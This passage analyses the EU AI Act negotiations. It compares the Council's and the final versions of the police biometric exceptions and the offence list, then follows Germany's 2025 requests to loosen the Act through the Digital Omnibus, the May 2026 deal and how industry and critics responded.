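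- Under the Council's wording, police in a hurry could also have postponed the assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Under the Act they can postpone only the registration of the system.
- The Council's exception for criminal investigations covered any "natural person", which could have included witnesses. The Act limits it to suspects.
- The Act adds the search for missing persons to the permitted purposes.
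- The list gave the Commission "systemic oversight and control" over how countries use the technology. In the Act, the Commission only publishes annual reports.

### From nineteen groups of offences to sixteen

The exception for locating suspects depends on a list of crimes. The Council's version has 19 entries, and the final version, in the European Commission's *Annex II*, has 16.

| Entry in the Council's list | In Annex II? |
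|---|---|
| Terrorism | Yes |
| Trafficking in human beings | Yes |
| Sexual exploitation of children and child pornography | Yes |
| Trafficking in drugs | Yes |
| Trafficking in weapons, munitions and explosives | Yes |
| Murder, grievous bodily injury | Yes |
| Trade in human organs and tissue | Yes |
| Trafficking in nuclear or radioactive materials | Yes |
| Kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking | Yes |
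| Crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court | Yes |
| Unlawful seizure of aircraft or ships | Yes |
| Rape | Yes |
| Computer crime | **No** |
| Environmental crime | Yes |
| Organised or armed robbery | Yes |
| Arson | **No** |
| Sabotage | Yes |
| Trafficking in cultural goods | **No** |
| Participation in a criminal organisation involved in a listed crime | Yes |

The remaining entries differ only slightly in wording. But the three deletions also narrow the last entry, because it refers back to the others. The Council's list would have covered a gang that deals only in stolen antiquities, but Annex II does not.

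Both versions are based on a list of 32 offences in a 2002 EU decision, and the negotiators ended up with half as many. Both also require the offence to carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, so the same act may qualify in one country and not in another. Although arson was left out, police may still use the technology in a case involving fire to prevent an imminent threat to life, but not to find an arsonist afterwards unless a listed offence also applies.

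### What became of the non-paper's demands

The final Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models" and regulates these models directly. According to an overview by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, providers must prepare technical documentation and give information to the companies that build on their models. The second duty is close to what the German AI Association had asked for. Providers must also publish a summary of their training content.

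Models with "systemic risk" face further duties. The Act defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their possible harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The three governments had opposed this two-tier approach. Computing power is one of the criteria, which both trade associations had advised against. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

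Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless considered the three governments largely successful, because most of the Parliament's binding obligations, such as fundamental rights checks, had disappeared. It added that only GPT-4 was then above the computing threshold for the stricter duties. The Act is less strict on developers than the Parliament's text of June 2023, but much stricter than the non-paper. The governments' proposed code of conduct became a code of practice in the Act, which providers can follow to show that they meet their legal duties.

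## Germany's 2025 requests to loosen the Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems were not due to apply until August 2026. Before then, the Commission began work on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. In October 2025, Germany's new government, a coalition of the CDU/CSU and the SPD under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, sent Brussels a wish list of about ten pages. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the AI Act section was particularly long, and some of the requests went far beyond the minor changes usual in such procedures.

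### Two German papers from October 2025

The wish list covered the AI Act, the Data Act, data protection and online privacy. It was vague on data protection, but Germany also sent a second paper on that subject alone, *German proposal for simplification of the GDPR* (2025), dated 23 October. The second paper contains finished wording for new articles. For instance, companies would get three working days instead of 72 hours to report a data breach, and could replace long privacy notices with a link or QR code. Germany later told the other governments that it had submitted a position paper on 23 October, in comments circulated as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

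netzpolitik.org published the data protection paper. The business school Frankfurt School (2026) credits the site with doing so on 23 October, but that is probably just the date on the paper. The site's copy sits in an upload folder for November, and the news service Table.Briefings had already reported on 31 October, in *GDPR* (2025), that it had obtained the letter.

There is no sign that netzpolitik.org also published the AI requests. Table.Briefings covered them on 30 October in *Digital omnibus* (2025). It is unclear whether someone leaked the paper containing them or the government released it. MLex's *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act* attributes the requests to the digital ministry, while heise online attributes them to the whole government, after weeks of internal negotiation. heise online's account is more likely, since in the Council Germany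 cited a position paper dated 23 October as its own.

That autumn, the site published a text on the AI Act from the Commission, not the German government. *Omnibus I und II zur Vereinfachung des EU-Digitalrechts*, on the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, credits netzpolitik.org as the source of the drafts of both omnibus laws, one of which amended the AI Act.

For the negotiations that followed, readers no longer depend on leaks alone, since the Council's document server also holds German comments from early 2026.

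### What Berlin wanted changed in the AI Act

The most important request was to delay the high-risk rules by a year. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Those for Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws, such as machines, toys and medical devices, were due to apply from 2 August 2027.

The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had called for a delay months earlier. Euronews reported that at a summit in Berlin in November, he argued that the world was moving so fast that the rules needed constant reworking. That is a weak reason for a one-year delay, since the technology will move just as fast the following year. A better, practical reason was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), added that guidance was still missing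 and that several countries had not finished setting up their supervisory authorities.

Germany also wanted to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment without replacing it. The assessment requires public authorities and some companies, such as banks that check people's creditworthiness, to work out whom a high-risk system could harm before they use it. heise online gives no specific reason for the request. Missing standards cannot explain it, because the standards cover how a manufacturer builds a system and the assessment covers how an authority or bank uses it. Among the known requests, this one mattered most for public authorities. Germany had lobbied for a police exemption in 2022, but heise online mentions no new one among the 2025 requests.

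Germany wanted the test for systemic risk in general-purpose models to be based on more than computing power. This was a much smaller demand than in 2023, when it opposed statutory rules for such models altogether.

The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, but not tests under real-world conditions. Germany wanted to exempt those tests too. heise online warned that this could erode the rules completely, since training a model is always research and development. The warning goes too far, because the exemption ends once a company puts the system on the market. But people on whom companies test unfinished systems, such as job applicants or patients, would lose protection.

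Another request concerned Article 63(1), which lets microenterprises with fewer than ten employees meet parts of one duty, the quality management system, in a simpler way. Germany wanted to extend it to all small and medium-sized companies, meaning those with up to 249 employees and €50 million in annual turnover. heise online calculated that 99 percent of companies in the EU would then escape many of the Act's obligations, but the change would only simplify parts of that one duty. heise online also points out, more convincingly, that a digital company with few employees can quickly affect a great many people.

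Germany also complained that EU laws define the same terms differently. Its examples included what counts as placing a product on the market, and which safety measures are necessary under the AI Act and under the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. A company that builds robots with AI has to comply with both laws.

Ireland's comments of February 2026 show that Germany had also suggested giving countries more time to set up their supervisory authorities, or at least a grace period before the Commission took legal action against those that missed the deadline. Ireland thought the idea deserved further consideration.

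### Machinery and the negotiations of 2026

The proposal the Commission presented on 19 November 2025 adopted the idea of a delay but tied the new dates to the completion of the standards. Several governments preferred fixed dates, and the Cypriot presidency included them in its second compromise text in February. By then, governments had written 226 pages of comments on the first compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Germany commented in December, January and February, and still called its views preliminary in the last round.

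The hardest question was how to regulate AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Annex I divides these products into two sections. The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to machines, toys and the other products in Section A, on top of the existing safety law. For the cars, aircraft and ships in Section B, the EU only has to take those duties into account when it writes new safety rules. The German industry federation BDI wanted to merge the sections and move the AI duties into the safety laws. In its paper *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it argued that overlapping requirements and unclear testing procedures could delay product launches.

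The Parliament included a merger in its position of March 2026. Shortly before the negotiators met on 28 April, Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* reported that several governments strongly opposed it. The talks then broke down over how to treat products that already had their own safety laws. Germany's complaint about the Machinery Regulation is consistent with the BDI's demand, but heise online's account of the October paper mentions only conflicting terms, not a merger.

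Negotiators reached a deal early on 7 May that keeps Section A but lets the Commission limit particular AI Act duties for products in that section if their own safety law gives equivalent protection. The text that the Council of the European Union circulated after the Parliament's vote adds that such limits must not reduce the level of protection.

The law that the Parliament adopted on 16 June also gives machinery special treatment by amending the Machinery Regulation, a change the Commission had not proposed. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) sees a clear shift towards regulating industrial AI through the safety laws for individual products. It advises manufacturers to keep assessing risks against the current state of the art until the standards appear.

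Germany had hoped for more, but government sources told Table.Briefings that Berlin would approve the deal in the committee of member states' ambassadors (*AI Omnibus*, 13 May 2026).

| German request | Result |
|---|---|
| Delay the high-risk rules by one year | Met. Annex I duties start on 2 August 2028, a year late. Annex III duties start on 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
| Align terms and reduce overlap with product laws | Partly met, through the machinery change, the Commission's new power and a narrower definition of "safety component" |
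| Ease duties for small and medium-sized companies | At least partly met. The law extends some relief to still larger companies, with up to about 750 employees |
| Delete the fundamental rights impact assessment | Probably refused |
| Exempt real-world tests for research | Probably refused |
| Change the criteria for systemic risk | Probably refused |
| More time to set up supervisory authorities | Unclear |

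The three "probably refused" verdicts rest on indirect evidence. After the Commission made its proposal, the BDI was still asking for the research exemption and the end of the impact assessment in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a paper in the Bundestag's lobby register. It also had its own requests on general-purpose AI. The main netzpolitik.org report on the deal, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Glismann and Köver, 2026), mentions none of these changes.

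The new definition of "safety component" helps determine which AI in a product counts as high-risk. It covers AI that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, but not AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient. Because the test depends on the provider's intentions, it invites the kind of evasion that Germany warned about in 2022.

### Industry's part

Companies were lobbying Berlin before the October papers went out. On 30 September 2025, BMW registered its aim of getting the federal government to press for more efficient digital rules in the EU, under a title that begins *Die Bundesregierung soll sich im Rahmen des Digital Omnibus* (2025). Bitkom followed on 15 October with *Ambitionierte Ausgestaltung des Digitalen Omnibuspakets auf EU-Ebene* (2025), which asks the Commission to remove overlaps between laws.

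Another, more specific paper in the register, *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, called for a delay of at least 24 months and for moving all the product rules of Section A into the individual safety laws. Germany asked for half that delay. The government shared industry's general aims, but the known documents do not show that it copied any company's list.

The link to the Commission is easier to see. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI Association, said in its press release *Digital Omnibus stärkt europäische KI-Unternehmen* (2025) that many proposals from the association's studies had reappeared in the Commission's text. Kilian had also co-written an interview study with Hacker and Costas, *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), which found that companies suffered more from overlapping laws than from the AI Act itself.

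This finding supports the best part of the government's case. Making a machine builder prove the same thing twice, under two laws with different definitions, does not make the machine safer. That is a reason to coordinate the laws, but it does little to justify deleting the impact assessment, which product safety laws do not replace.

BDI was satisfied with the later dates, which it said gave companies time to plan. It was also satisfied that AI in machinery no longer falls under the strict rules automatically.

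### What critics feared and what they won

The European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the same change, Glismann and Köver report, warning that AI in machines would escape the AI Act's supervision even though people could get hurt when it fails. BEUC also called the Commission's power to limit the Act's duties a back door for further deregulation. The law requires equivalent protection, and the Parliament and Council can block such decisions. But the Commission first judges what is equivalent, and BEUC has reason to watch how generously it does this.

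The delay also means that people whom AI systems assess at work, in education, in asylum procedures or in police investigations must wait until December 2027 for most of the protections due under the Act in 2026. Digitale Gesellschaft (2025), a German digital rights group, had published an open letter warning that the omnibus would abolish some safeguards and postpone others, including penalties for selling dangerous AI systems.

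Critics won one of their points. Under the original Act, a provider who decides that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk must still register it in a public database. The Commission's leaked draft would have removed this duty and left such cases to the provider's own assessment, but the final deal kept it. The deal also added a ban on "nudifiers", apps that create sexualised images of real people without their consent, after users of the chatbot Grok had made millions of such images within days.

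Campaigners drew more on the Commission's leaked drafts than on the German papers. The privacy group noyb based its objections in *Open letter* (2025) on those drafts, and 127 organisations signed a further protest letter on 13 November. But in a joint statement published by Amnesty International (2025), Tom Jennissen of Digitale Gesellschaft called the German government's role extremely worrying and accused it of blaming data protection for Germany's slow digitalisation.

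Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026) makes the closest use of the paper that netzpolitik.org had published. It compares Germany's data protection requests with the Commission's proposals. Germany was more cautious about especially sensitive data, such as health records. The Commission wanted to loosen the protection of this data for training AI models, while Germany wanted easier access to it only in emergencies such as a pandemic.

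This part of the omnibus is still under negotiation. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a position that would open up personal data for AI training, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.
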